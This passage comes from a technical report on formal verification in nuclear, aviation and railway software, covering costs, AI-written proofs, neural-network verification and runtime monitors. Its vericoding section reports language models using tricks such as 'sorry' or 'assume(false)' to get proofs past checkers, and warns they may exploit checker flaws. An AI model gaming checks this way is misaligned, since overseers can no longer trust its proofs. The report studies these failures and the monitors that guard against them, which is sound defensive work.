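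Littlewood and Rushby reply that assessors already make such judgements, and that their formula lets others scrutinise each one. They also describe a version that does not need the estimates to be independent. An assessor who is 95% sure that *p*_A is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% sure that *p*_B is below 10⁻⁴, can be at least 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. But this puts no limit on how high the failure probability might be in the remaining 15%. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the argument to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

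The argument is more convincing as design advice than as a source of numbers. It supports keeping one channel simple enough to prove correct, whatever value an assessor gives *p*_B.

### What the rules ask for

Nuclear, aviation and railway rules differ in how they treat formal methods, but none of those compared here makes them compulsory.

IEC 60880 is the international standard for software in the most important nuclear safety systems. Its second edition, from 2006, allows formal methods without requiring them. The common position goes into more detail about how much they should count. It is not law, but its "shall" clauses have the unanimous support of the task force. Four of its conditions matter most:

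- A developer earns credit for the specific evidence that a formal method produced, and none just for having used one.
- The developer must state what the method cannot express, such as some timing requirements, and cover the gap in another way.
- The method must already have succeeded in a comparable application.
- All the technical staff involved must be able to understand the notation.

The third condition favours established methods and makes the first use of a new one hard to license. The Darlington tables of 1989 were hard to read, so the fourth condition would have been a problem for them. The task force considers its positions applicable to AI, including machine learning, that engineers propose for a nuclear plant.

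It advises "extreme caution" about any claim that a single software-based system fails less than once in ten thousand demands, and a proof does not remove this limit.

In Britain, the developer must show production excellence, meaning good practice throughout development, and people independent of the supplier must carry out confidence-building measures on the finished product. This approach goes back at least to Sizewell B. According to Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, an energy minister said in 1991 that the regulator wanted excellence of production, independent design assessment and comprehensive testing. Neither requirement explicitly makes formal proof compulsory. But because MALPAS was used at Sizewell B and planned for Hinkley Point C, a developer of a comparable system should expect to need similar analysis.

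The common position sets out similar independent checks for smart sensors, which contain their own software. The checks become stricter as the claimed reliability rises. If the sensor is allowed to fail more than once in a hundred demands, the assessor may not need its source code. At one in a hundred, the task force expects analysis of the code, though it accepts statistical testing if the supplier will not release it. At one in a thousand, analysis of the code is mandatory. This can be a large job, since one sensor had 16,000 lines of code for measuring and 100,000 more for communication.

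The US NRC is not a member of the task force. It publishes the common position with two appendices of its own, but doesn't endorse it for regulatory use. The NRC's own guidance concentrates on common-cause failure. NEI (2021), a draft from the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, explains that Revision 8 of this guidance gives three ways to remove such a failure from further consideration: diversity within the system, testing, and alternative methods. A proof would most naturally count as an alternative method. The NRC has since revised the guidance. HARDENS was part of the NRC's research into whether proof could make reviews faster.

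Littlewood and Rushby interpret DO-178B, the older guidelines for aircraft software, as a way of gathering evidence that a program may be perfect, since no one can test it to the required level. They expected the next edition to accept formal verification. DO-178C, published in 2011, does so through a supplement, DO-333. A developer can use formal analysis to meet some objectives that would otherwise need reviews or tests. The developer must show that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false, and must still run some tests on the real computer.

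The railway standard EN 50128 (2011) is the most favourable to formal methods. It "highly recommends" them for software at the two highest safety levels, though developers can choose other approved combinations of techniques. Its replacement, EN 50716 (2023), still includes formal methods.

| Rules | Edition | Treatment of formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 60880 (nuclear) | 2006 | Optional |
| Common position (nuclear) | 2026 | Credit for specific evidence, under conditions |
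| Britain (nuclear) | Current practice | No named method; independent analysis of the finished product |
| United States (nuclear) | Current practice | Not required; under study |
| DO-178C with DO-333 (aircraft) | 2011 | Optional; credit in place of some reviews and tests |
| EN 50128, then EN 50716 (railways) | 2011, 2023 | Recommended, most strongly at the highest safety levels |

### The safety case

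Regulators weigh a proof together with all the other evidence. Many ask for a safety case, which breaks the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims and explains how the evidence supports each one. AI developers have borrowed the idea for their own systems. For the pressure trip, part of a safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The pressure limit is right for this plant | Accident analysis; review by plant engineers |
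| The program trips whenever two of four readings reach the limit | Proof |
| The machine code does what the program says | A proven compiler, or a comparison of the two |
| The breakers open in time | Tests on the real equipment |
| The whole system fails less than once in a thousand demands | 4,603 realistic tests without a failure |

The proof establishes the second claim for every combination of readings but does not support the first or fourth. If a claim has no evidence, the table has an empty cell.

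A safety case provides no method for combining different kinds of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini complained that engineers usually combine test results, track record and design arguments informally and often unconvincingly. Combining them by formal calculation would not make weak evidence strong, either. They estimated that a good track record followed by a long failure-free test justifies only a little more confidence than the test alone.

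The common position requires the regulator and the plant's operator to agree at the start of a project which evidence the developer will produce, when, and what each piece will contribute. At Darlington, they agreed on this only after the first version of the software was finished.

The operator also has to justify relying on a proof or certificate for a ready-made component, such as a sensor or an operating system. The task force points out that a certificate is not specific to a plant, so the operator has to identify every difference between what the certifier examined and what the plant will use, including the software version, and explain why the certificate still holds despite them.

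### Independent assessors

Developers can overlook their own mistakes or feel pressure to finish, so the common position requires a review by competent people from a different organisation who took no part in the development. The reviewers must examine the final version of the software and, where practicable, use different tools from the developer's. As outsiders, they may know less about the system and have trouble getting information.

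Finnish rules require an independent third party to assess systems of considerable safety significance. *Model Checking for Licensing Support in the Finnish Nuclear Industry* (Pakonen, Valkonen and colleagues, 2014) describes how VTT did this with model checking during a modernisation project at the Loviisa plant. The plant's owner, Fortum, chose the functions to check without involving the supplier. At least two VTT experts worked on each stage and reviewed each other's results. VTT was to write reports that Fortum could submit to the regulator, but Fortum abandoned the project in 2014 because of delays and hired a different supplier.

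Pakonen and colleagues observe that a design error found by model checking is indisputable evidence, but that the value of a check that finds no errors is harder to judge. A regulator faces the same difficulty with a successful proof.

A regulator seldom has the staff to repeat a whole verification. It can instead follow one function through every document, from the requirements to the code, proofs and tests, as in the Darlington redesign. If the developers do not know which function the regulator will choose, they have a reason to do all the work equally well.

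Checking a slice is more likely to reveal a repeated error than an isolated one. If the developers misunderstood a timing rule and made the same mistake everywhere, almost any slice will show it. But if one block in ten contains an unrelated error, an assessor who checks one block at random has a 90% chance of missing these errors, and would need to check 29 blocks for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

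## Costs and timescales, and what proofs written by AI change

The licence applicant pays for the proof, tools, training, outside reviewers and any delay. Few projects have published these costs, and each team counted them differently. These figures matter more now that language models can write some proofs, because the possible saving depends on how much of a project's cost goes on proof.

### What seven projects cost

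The table below adds one project, Tokeneer, to those in earlier sections. The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed Tokeneer to check people's smartcards and fingerprints before letting them into a secure area. The British company Praxis then rebuilt one component of it in SPARK. Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues (2009) report in *Verification and Formal Methods* that three people working part-time did this in a year, taking 260 person-days in total. Reviewers have since found two defects, both by reading the code.

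Klein et al. (2014) put the effort of proving that the seL4 kernel's C code meets its specification at 20 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the group that created the kernel, puts the whole project at about 25 person-years, including design and programming. A 2016 blog post from the same group, *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*, puts the cost at less than $400 per line, excluding one-off spending on tools and proof libraries. CompCert's developers estimated in 2009 that the compiler and its proof had taken about three person-years.

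| Project | Size | What the engineers proved | Person-years | Calendar time | Cost per line | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darlington, first version | 26,000 lines | The code matches the requirement tables | 35, for verification | 13 months | About C$150 | Craigen and colleagues |
| Sizewell B | 100,000 lines | The code meets its specification | 250, for all checks | – | – | Welbourne |
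| SACEM | 21,000 lines, 63% of them safety-critical | The safety-critical code meets its specification | About 100, for validating the whole system | – | – | Woodcock and colleagues |
| Paris line 14 | 86,000 lines of Ada | The program refines its B specification | 0.6, for guiding proofs only | – | – | Woodcock and colleagues |
| Tokeneer | 9,939 lines in the core, 3,697 in support software | Properties of the core | 1.2, for the whole project | 1 year | – | Woodcock and colleagues |
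| seL4 | 8,700 lines | The C code meets its specification | 25, for the whole project | 4 years 3 months | Under $400, without one-off tools | Trustworthy Systems; Klein et al.; *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* |
| CompCert, 2009 version | About 5,900 lines of compiler | Compiling preserves a program's meaning | 3, for compiler and proof | – | – | Its developers |

At Darlington, verifying 26,000 lines of code took 35 person-years and cost C$4 million, or about 740 lines per person-year and C$150 per line. Both rates depend on a doubtful line count. Only 2,547 lines in one of the two shutdown systems were executable, so the team may have verified executable code several times more slowly than 740 lines per person-year.

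The C$150 per line also excludes the two- to three-month delay to the licence, which cost ten to fifteen times as much as the verification. Counting the whole delay as a cost of the proof raises the figure to between C$1,700 and C$2,500 per line. That probably overstates the proof's cost, since the regulator had already rejected the earlier evidence.

The same division for line 14 gives about 145,000 lines per person-year, nearly 200 times the Darlington rate. The rate is so high because the 0.6 person-years cover only the time people spent guiding the 8.1% of proofs that the tool could not finish alone. They exclude writing the 115,000 lines of B, which surely took much more work. The Sizewell B figure, by contrast, includes document reviews and tests, and the SACEM figure includes software that nobody verified formally.

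The proofs also differ in strength. The Darlington team compared tables by hand, while the seL4 team had a theorem prover check every step. Lines per day are a poor guide even within one company. Praxis wrote 38 lines of core code per day on Tokeneer but, according to Craigen and colleagues, only 16.5 on an earlier set of design tools, for which it wrote a formal specification. The proofs in Tokeneer can hardly explain the faster rate. The two systems had different purposes and languages, and Praxis had more than a decade of extra experience by the time it built Tokeneer.

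### First proofs and later ones

Much of the work in a first proof is learning how to do it. Trustworthy Systems thinks it could repeat its work on seL4 in under ten person-years, which implies that at least fifteen of the original 25 went on research, new tools and proof libraries. Nobody has tested this estimate by doing the work again.

The avionics company Rockwell Collins spent more than 300 hours per instruction on its proofs for the AAMP5 processor, partly because its engineers were new to the theorem prover PVS and had to develop supporting theories. Woodcock and colleagues report that the cost fell by almost a factor of ten for the company's next processor, the AAMP-FV, for which the team verified 54 of the 80 instructions. But the AAMP5 techniques failed on the more complex instructions and the team had to devise new techniques, so the saving applied mainly to work that resembled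 the AAMP5 proofs.

The B method brought a similar gain. After using B for line 14, engineers applied it to a driverless shuttle at Roissy airport near Paris. The B text was 59% longer than line 14's, but people spent 35% less time guiding proofs because the tool completed 96.7% of them by itself.

Better tools can also make mechanised proof affordable where it once seemed too expensive. In the 1990s, the developers of Mondex, a smartcard that stored electronic cash, wrote a 200-page proof by hand because they expected a theorem prover to cost too much. In 2006, several research groups repeated the work with tools, and mechanising the original proofs cost only 10% of what the product had cost to develop.

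### Changing a verified program

Once a proof exists, engineers have to maintain it. Klein et al. describe a redesign of seL4's scheduler, the part that decides which program runs next. The change affected almost every place where the kernel used the scheduler, and repairing the proof took nine person-months.

Proving a new property can take less effort than changing verified code. The proof that seL4 prevents unauthorised changes to data took 7.4 person-months. The team proved this property for the short abstract specification, and the existing refinement proof extended the result to the C code. The confidentiality proof took 40.7 person-months, nearly half of which went on removing choices that the specification had left open and repairing older proofs. Klein et al. estimate that proving confidentiality directly for the C code would have taken at least 20 person-years, about six times as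 long.

The work of repairing proofs can also delay improvements. seL4 has a fast routine for passing messages between programs. The verified version took 227 processor cycles, compared with 188 for the best unverified version. The developers saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster one, but the routine kept changing with each generation of processors, and each small gain would have needed more proof work.

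### Training and delay

The Darlington engineers told Craigen and colleagues that a newcomer could become familiar with the notation in a couple of days and proficient in a couple of months. A larger team at a Japanese company also learned a formal notation, to develop software for payment chips in mobile phones. None of the 50 to 60 staff had used the notation before. They received a course in Japanese and had a consultant throughout the project.

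Delay is harder to budget for. After Darlington, some of the utility's managers put off replacing hardware with software, even where this made economic and technical sense, because they could not predict what licensing would cost. Cost-per-line figures leave out this effect on later projects.

### Whether early detection pays for the proof

Supporters often argue that formal methods save money by exposing mistakes early. Correcting a requirement on paper may take an afternoon, while correcting it in an operating plant may require new code, new tests and a new approval. The NRC bases part of its research on the idea that repair costs grow exponentially as a project goes on. The idea comes from studies of other industries, so the size of the effect in nuclear engineering is uncertain.

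The best example in favour of formal methods comes from the chipmaker Inmos, which in the 1980s developed the arithmetic unit of its T800 processor both formally and conventionally, at the same time. The formal development finished at least three months sooner, and Inmos estimated that each month of delay cost $1 million. Woodcock and colleagues report that only two bugs turned up afterwards. A translation program had introduced one and an engineer's manual optimisation the other, so neither came from the part with the proof. This is the closest the field has to a fair comparison, but it covers only one chip, and arithmetic has an unusually exact specification because an international standard defines the right answer.

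Evidence from the Japanese payment chips is less conclusive. The team found 440 defects in its requirements and specifications, 278 of them as a direct result of using the formal notation. The team certainly caught these defects early, but calculating the savings would require knowing how many of them ordinary testing would have found, and at what cost.

According to Galois' *How Do You Modernize Safety Critical Designs in Nuclear Power?*, the HARDENS trip system took nine months' work, at "a tiny fraction" of the usual cost. The company gives no figures, and the cost of a demonstrator does not include licensing.

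Whether proof is expensive also depends on what it replaces. According to *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*, seL4 cost two to three times as much as an unverified kernel from a similar university team. But Trustworthy Systems cites a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for conventional certification at a high security level. At that rate, seL4 would have cost $8.7 million, compared with about $3.5 million at seL4's $400 per line. On these figures, proof makes ordinary software more expensive, but it costs less than conventional certification when software would have to be certified anyway. The developers of seL4 made both comparisons and have an interest in the result.

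### What the surveys found about cost

Surveys have not settled whether formal methods raise or lower costs, because few projects kept the necessary records. A preprint by Woodcock and colleagues describes a survey of 54 industrial projects that had used formal methods. Respondents reported better quality for 92% of the projects and worse quality for none. They gave a view on cost for only 10%, or about five projects, saying it had fallen in two and risen in three.

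*Industrial Practice in Formal Methods*, a review of 62 projects by Bicarregui, Fitzgerald and colleagues, gives a much more favourable result, although the researchers are largely the same. Half the projects reported on cost, and reductions outnumbered increases by five to one. The eight extra projects cannot explain the difference, because even if all eight had reported on cost, the total would be about 13 projects, not 31. The researchers may have gone back to the participants or classified their answers differently, but until someone explains the change, neither result is a good basis for a budget.

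Both samples are also biased towards successful projects. The researchers chose projects that they knew from publications, mailing lists and personal contacts, and 85% of the responses in the larger review came from projects whose staff already had experience of formal methods. Bicarregui and colleagues say that their review is not a statistical survey. One participant in the preprint estimated that formal methods had added about 10% to the design effort and greatly reduced maintenance, but acknowledged that the maintenance estimate rested on assumed fault rates.

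In 1993, Craigen and colleagues wrote that formal methods had no generally accepted cost model, and that their value was hard to establish where a company could reach high quality by other means or cared most about getting to market quickly. This had not changed much by 2020, when Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol questioned 130 specialists for *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*. About 74% thought that formal methods pay for themselves immediately or in the medium to long term. The respondents had made their careers in the subject, and one of them commented that the benefits "cannot be quantified clearly".

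There is a reasonable case that formal methods save money when a late fault is extremely expensive, as it was for Intel with its Pentium chip. There is no comparable evidence for most software.

### What practitioners call the barriers

Cost ranks low among the reasons practitioners give for the limited use of formal methods. The 2013 *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* reports interviews with 31 people at nine US aerospace organisations. They named problems with education 27 times and with tools 20 times, but cost only six times.

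The specialists in 2020 gave similar answers:

| Barrier | Share of specialists who chose it |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack training | 71.5% |
| Academic tools are limited and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| Formal methods do not fit into the industrial design process | 66.9% |
| They are hard to learn | 63.8% |
| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% |
| They cost too much, with no immediate benefit in view | 26.9% |

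This ranking probably understates the importance of cost, because training people and working around poor tools both take money. Some barriers are more personal. One engineer told Bicarregui and colleagues that "people like making things work" and complained about the lack of visible progress early on.

Engineers who adopted formal methods moved towards those that need less human effort. Among the projects in the preprint by Woodcock and colleagues, the share that used model checking rose from 14% in the 1990s to 59% in the 2000s. The share that used proof fell from 33% to 22%, though the sample is too small to show a real decline. Language models could make proof more attractive by doing much of the skilled labour.

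### How a language model writes a proof

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested whether language models can write a program and its proof together from a formal specification. They call this "vericoding". One of their tasks is to add two binary numbers, each stored as a list of zeros and ones with the lowest digit first. The specification has two requirements:

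- The result contains only zeros and ones.
- The value of the result equals the sum of the values of the two inputs.

The model then works in a loop:

1. It receives the specification, with gaps where the program and proof should go, and fills the gaps.
2. A filter searches its answer for known ways of cheating.
3. A checker accepts or rejects the completed file.
4. If the filter or checker finds a problem, the model receives the error messages and tries again.

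Suppose the model's first program omits the carry. It adds [1] and [1] and returns [0], whose value is 0 instead of 2. The checker cannot establish the second requirement and reports an error there. The model adds the carry, and the program now returns [0, 1], whose value is 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. A test could have found this mistake, but the checker accepts the new version only if the proof covers lists of every length.

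For most tasks the models had five attempts, and for a harder group on arithmetic with very large numbers they had ten. Nobody helped them between attempts. They could change the program as well as the proof, so they could replace a hard-to-verify program with a simpler one. The Darlington engineers did much the same in their redesign, though it took them years.

The filter is necessary because proof languages have legitimate shortcuts for unfinished work. In Lean, a programmer can write `sorry` in place of a proof and finish it later. In Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, the line `assume(false)` makes the checker accept a false statement as true, so every later requirement passes. Bursuc and colleagues also added checks for tricks they caught models using during the experiments.

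### How often it works

The models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass most proof obligations to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to write more of the proof itself. The tasks also differed, since 4,006 of the 6,368 usable Lean tasks came from a collection with no counterpart in Dafny or Verus, so the percentages do not measure the difficulty of the languages alone.

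Models do better when they only have to add a proof to an existing Dafny program, where their success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. These results date from September 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then, so current ones would probably score higher.

Most of the tasks involve a single function, whereas the proofs in a real system depend on one another. The new scheduler in seL4 broke several conditions that other proofs relied on, and the team had to establish a new condition for the whole kernel. If a program has 100 functions and a model has an independent 96% chance of succeeding on each, it will complete all 100 less than 2% of the time. On average it will leave four for an engineer, and these are likely to be the hardest.

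AI has verified at least one useful program larger than a single function. In 2026, AI agents wrote both the file-compression program lean-zip, described earlier, and its proofs, and testers found faults only in code that the proofs did not cover. One success does not establish how often AI would succeed, though, and compression is easy to specify because decompressing the file must return the original.

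### Trusting the proof and reviewing the specification

It does not matter who wrote a proof if a reliable checker has accepted it. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 without knowing who found them. A proof checker similarly tests each step against fixed rules, and the result is the same whether the step came from an expert or from a language model that has made many mistakes.

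People still have to trust the checker. Language models may increase this concern, because they can try far more variations than a person and may find a flaw that nobody has noticed. The mismatch that Trail of Bits found in Lean's string function is the kind of flaw they could exploit. A filter for known exploits would not catch a new one, so a second, independently written checker is more valuable when AI writes the proofs.

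The specification needs a different kind of review. If someone left out the second requirement in the binary addition task, a program that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list contains nothing other than zeros and ones. Even the complete specification allows [0, 1, 0, 0] as well as [0, 1] for the number two, since zeros at the high end do not change the value. If another program expects the shortest form, the combination could fail even though the proof is valid.

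Bursuc and colleagues found such problems in their own collection. They used language models to translate specifications from one language to another, then had a language model compare each translation with the original to catch any that had replaced a demanding requirement with "true", which every program satisfies. They also inspected a random sample by hand and still found "a handful" of specifications with trivial solutions. Some had lost a requirement in translation, and others came from human-written originals that were already incomplete.

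AI also wrote 883 new Dafny specifications for the collection, based on a set of Python programming exercises. Of the specifications, 206 (23%) failed later checks on compilation, formatting and quality. These checks are good at finding specifications that the tool cannot read, but they are much less likely to catch a well-written specification that requires too little of the program.

Solving a task with a weak specification counts as much as solving a demanding one, so the success rates may be slightly too high. Giving the models a plain-English description of each task did not significantly improve their results. They could satisfy the checker from the formal specification alone, so a pass does not show that a program does what its users need.

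A reviewer should therefore read the specification without relying on the AI that wrote the program. If the same AI writes both the specification and the program, it can make the same mistake in each, as happened with the controller program in PLCWorld. This review can be a large job. Tokeneer's specification had about 100 pages for fewer than 10,000 lines of core code, and the specification for the Japanese payment chip had 677 pages.

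### Where AI could save the most

Writing and proving Tokeneer's core code took 29% of the project's effort, while requirements, specification and design took 37%. If an AI had done that coding and proof with no human effort, the project would still have needed about 185 of its 260 person-days. On Paris Métro line 14, an AI that guided every proof the automatic prover left unfinished would have saved only about seven person-months on a program of 86,000 lines.

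The seL4 project had much more to gain from AI. Its main proof took 20 of the 25 person-years, so an AI that wrote it could have saved up to four-fifths of the labour. AI could help even more when the kernel changes. The developers left a faster message routine unverified because repairing the proof was not worth the effort. If a language model could repair the proof overnight, they could verify such improvements as they made them.

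For a reactor held up as Darlington was, a shorter wait for the licence would save far more money than cheaper proofs. But the regulator would still have to review the requirements, the assumptions and the tests. Under the common position, a formal method should also have succeeded in a comparable application, so the first developer to submit AI-written proofs for a reactor might have to spend time justifying the proof checker and how the team used it.

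## Proofs about neural networks and monitors that override them

People or language models wrote the programs in the earlier sections to meet requirements. A neural network's behavior comes instead from a training program, which adjusts the network's numbers, called parameters, until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. An engineer cannot compare these parameters with a requirement row by row, as the Darlington teams did with code. But once training ends, the network is a fixed mathematical function, so engineers can still prove properties of it.

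### What a proof about a network establishes

A formal specification for a network N usually gives a region X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The proof obligation is:

for every *x* in X, N(*x*) is in Y.

Many networks use a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit). ReLU(*z*) equals *z* if *z* is positive, and 0 otherwise. Each unit of the network multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds them up and applies ReLU to the sum. Here is a tiny network with one input and two such units:

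*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5)

Suppose *y* must stay below 0.6 whenever *x* is between 0 and 1. An analyser could start with intervals, as in abstract interpretation. ReLU(*x*) lies in [0, 1] and ReLU(*x* − 0.5) lies in [0, 0.5], so the subtraction rule gives [−0.5, 1] for *y*. The proof fails because the upper end exceeds 0.6. But *y* could reach 1 only if *x* were 1 in one unit and at most 0.5 in the other. This is the same kind of false alarm as the *x* − *x* example in the section on static analysis.

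Splitting the problem into two cases removes the false alarm:

| Case | ReLU(*x*) | ReLU(*x* − 0.5) | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ *x* ≤ 0.5 | *x* | 0 | *x*, so from 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 ≤ *x* ≤ 1 | *x* | *x* − 0.5 | always 0.5 |

In both cases *y* is between 0 and 0.5, which proves that it stays below 0.6. The analyser has to use the formulas, because intervals alone would still give [0, 1] for the bottom row.

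### Why the cases multiply

Each ReLU is either on (passing its value through) or off (giving 0), so a network with *n* of them can have up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that verifying properties of these networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long on the worst examples.

In practice, tools can avoid most of the cases. In the example above, ReLU(*x*) is on throughout the region, so there are only two cases to check instead of four. Straight-line bounds help even more. ReLU(*z*) is never less than *z*, so

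*y* ≤ *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5,

which proves the requirement without any splitting. Modern tools calculate bounds of this kind for the whole network and split a case only when the bounds are too loose. If a region contains an input that breaks the requirement, the tool can return it as a counterexample.

### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested their tool, Reluplex, on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had replaced a 2-gigabyte table of precalculated advice with 45 small neural networks that took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, which describe the speeds and relative positions of two aircraft. It scores five possible instructions: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

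Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot rule out a wrong instruction between the tested points. Using Reluplex, Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. They also found an input for which one network's advice differed from the original table, and planned to retrain that network. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with at most about 20 hidden units.

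Reluplex took 50 hours to prove one property of a single network and ran out of time on another. It could often settle the rest of the ReLUs after splitting on about 10% of them, but that was still a lot of work.

These proofs are about the advice and do not guarantee that the aircraft will miss each other, which also depends on how both aircraft move afterwards. Katz and colleagues left that movement for later work. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki, 2026) describes a separate competition for tools that prove properties of a network together with the machine it controls.

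### What tools could prove in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, proving 139 properties and refuting 47, with a 116-second limit for each. These included the property on which Reluplex had run out of time. Part of the improvement comes from faster hardware, since the tools now run on graphics processors.

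The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had these results on four sets of problems:

| Network's task | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | The advice suits the encounter | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | The prediction stays within a set range or moves in the right direction | 45 | 17 | 0 |
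| Generating pictures of a vehicle ahead | 500,000–68 million | 5 | The vehicle appears at the requested distance | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Sorting pictures into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to the pixels do not change the class | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The number of inputs that vary can matter as much as the size of the network. Halving the range of each of five inputs divides the input region into 32 smaller boxes, which a tool can check separately. Doing the same with 3,072 inputs would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

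α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. This figure flatters the tools, because their developers vote on which problems belong in that track. On a new set of difficult image problems, the best result was 38 out of 60.

The networks did not get much bigger between 2025 and 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same size ranges for its problem sets as the 2026 report. Both years included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the largest network in the competition, to encourage work on larger networks. The bigger change in 2026 was a new specification language that can express properties involving several networks, or several runs of the same one. For example, an engineer can use it to require that one output never falls as a certain input rises.

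The organisers also recorded incorrect results from the tools, including one from α,β-CROWN, 58 from another established tool and 94 from a third. Some of these were missing or invalid counterexamples. A false proof is usually discovered only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so there may be other undiscovered errors. Rounding is another source of uncertainty, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while the real network rounds its results at every step. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

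Vibecheck came second. Its developers built it in two months, using the AI coding assistant Claude Code for most of the work, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

### From pictures to language models

The usual property for an image classifier is called local robustness. For a picture *x* with pixel values *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the region contains every picture *x*′ such that

|*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every *i*,

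and the network must give all of them the same class as *x*. This is easy to state because it needs only the picture and one number, ε. But the proof covers only pictures that are almost identical to *x*. It does not apply to a new photograph of the same object from another angle.

Even this modest property is hard to prove. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained to be easy to verify. It classified 83.5% of 10,000 test pictures correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove both correctness and robustness to changes of 2/255 of the brightness range for only 66.0%. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, about 3% of the range, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

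The language models in everyday use are far larger than most of these networks, and use an architecture called the transformer. The competition includes two transformers for images, with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, which their developers deliberately made shallow and narrow. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over two million times as many, and nothing in the competition is close to that size. Researchers have begun working towards proofs about GPT models.

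Language also makes the region harder to define, because a word can't be changed by 1/255 the way a pixel can. One set of problems, safeNLP, includes a classifier that detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. To define the region, the researchers took a sentence, generated variations with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box around these points, and the tools had to prove that a classifier with 4,000 parameters gave the right answer everywhere in the box.

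A successful proof covers the small classifier, but the language model that produces its numerical inputs is trusted without proof. A rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box of inputs the proof covers, and the box may include sentences with a different meaning.

A requirement that a model never gives a harmful answer is harder still, because it needs a set Y that contains every harmless answer and no harmful ones, and nobody has a formula for that set. The same instructions for handling a chemical may help a laboratory technician and a poisoner, so the text alone does not determine whether an answer is harmful. An engineer could train another network to detect harm and prove that its score stays low, but that network would also make mistakes. The picture generator in the table has the same weakness, because a second network estimates how far away the vehicle is. The proof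 shows only that the second network outputs the right distance for the picture.

### Monitors that take over

Engineers can sometimes avoid proving anything about the network by verifying only a runtime monitor, which is a much simpler program, and a simple fallback controller. The network runs the machine while the monitor checks whether the machine is getting too close to a limit. If it is, the monitor switches control to the fallback, which brings the machine to a safe state.

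Suppose a network flies an aircraft over flat ground and must keep it at least 100 metres up. The aircraft is descending at 20 metres per second, and the monitor takes two seconds to detect the danger and hand control to the fallback. In the worst case, the network increases the descent speed by 5 metres per second every second during that time, so the aircraft falls 50 metres and ends up descending at 30 metres per second. If the fallback can slow the descent by 5 metres per second every second, it needs another six seconds and 90 metres to level out. The monitor must therefore start to act at 100 + 50 + 90 = 240 metres.

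To generalise this, call a state recoverable if the fallback can bring the aircraft to a safe state from there without crossing the limit. The engineers have to prove two things:

- From every recoverable state in which the monitor leaves the network in control, the next state is also recoverable, whatever the network commands.
- The monitor hands over in every other recoverable state, and the fallback then works as intended.

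If the aircraft starts in a recoverable state, it can never cross the limit. The argument does not depend on the network's parameters, so it applies to a network of any size and remains valid after retraining, whereas a proof about the network itself applies only to one set of parameters.

A reactor's protection system overrides its control system in much the same way. Littlewood and Rushby's argument for pairing a complex channel with a simple, provable one also supports this design.

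### Three conditions, tested on an aircraft and an AI agent

A monitor of this kind needs a danger variable it can measure, a known safe state, and enough time to reach that state. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, for example to send emails, run commands or make payments. It meets these conditions less well than a reactor or an aircraft:

| Condition | Reactor | Aircraft | AI agent with tools |
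|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable danger variable | Pressure, temperature | Height, speed, distance to other aircraft | Money spent or files deleted, but not deception |
| Known safe state | Control rods in the core, with cooling | Stopped on the ground; in the air, only a temporary state such as a climb | Stopped, if no task is half finished |
| Time to reach it | Allowed for in the plant's safety analysis | Depends on height and speed | None, once an irreversible action is complete |

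An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and climbing to avoid the ground may take it towards another aircraft, so the fallback has to handle both dangers at once. The monitor also needs its own source of information. One network in the competition steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. If its monitor relied on the same network to estimate the aircraft's position, one error could make both fail. Satellite positioning would avoid this. The fallback is also simpler on a taxiway, because the aircraft can brake.

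A monitor can also cause harm by intervening when it shouldn't, and a proof that it always takes over in time does not rule this out. At Warsaw, the A320's simple rule for detecting a landing kept the spoilers and reverse thrust locked while the crew needed them.

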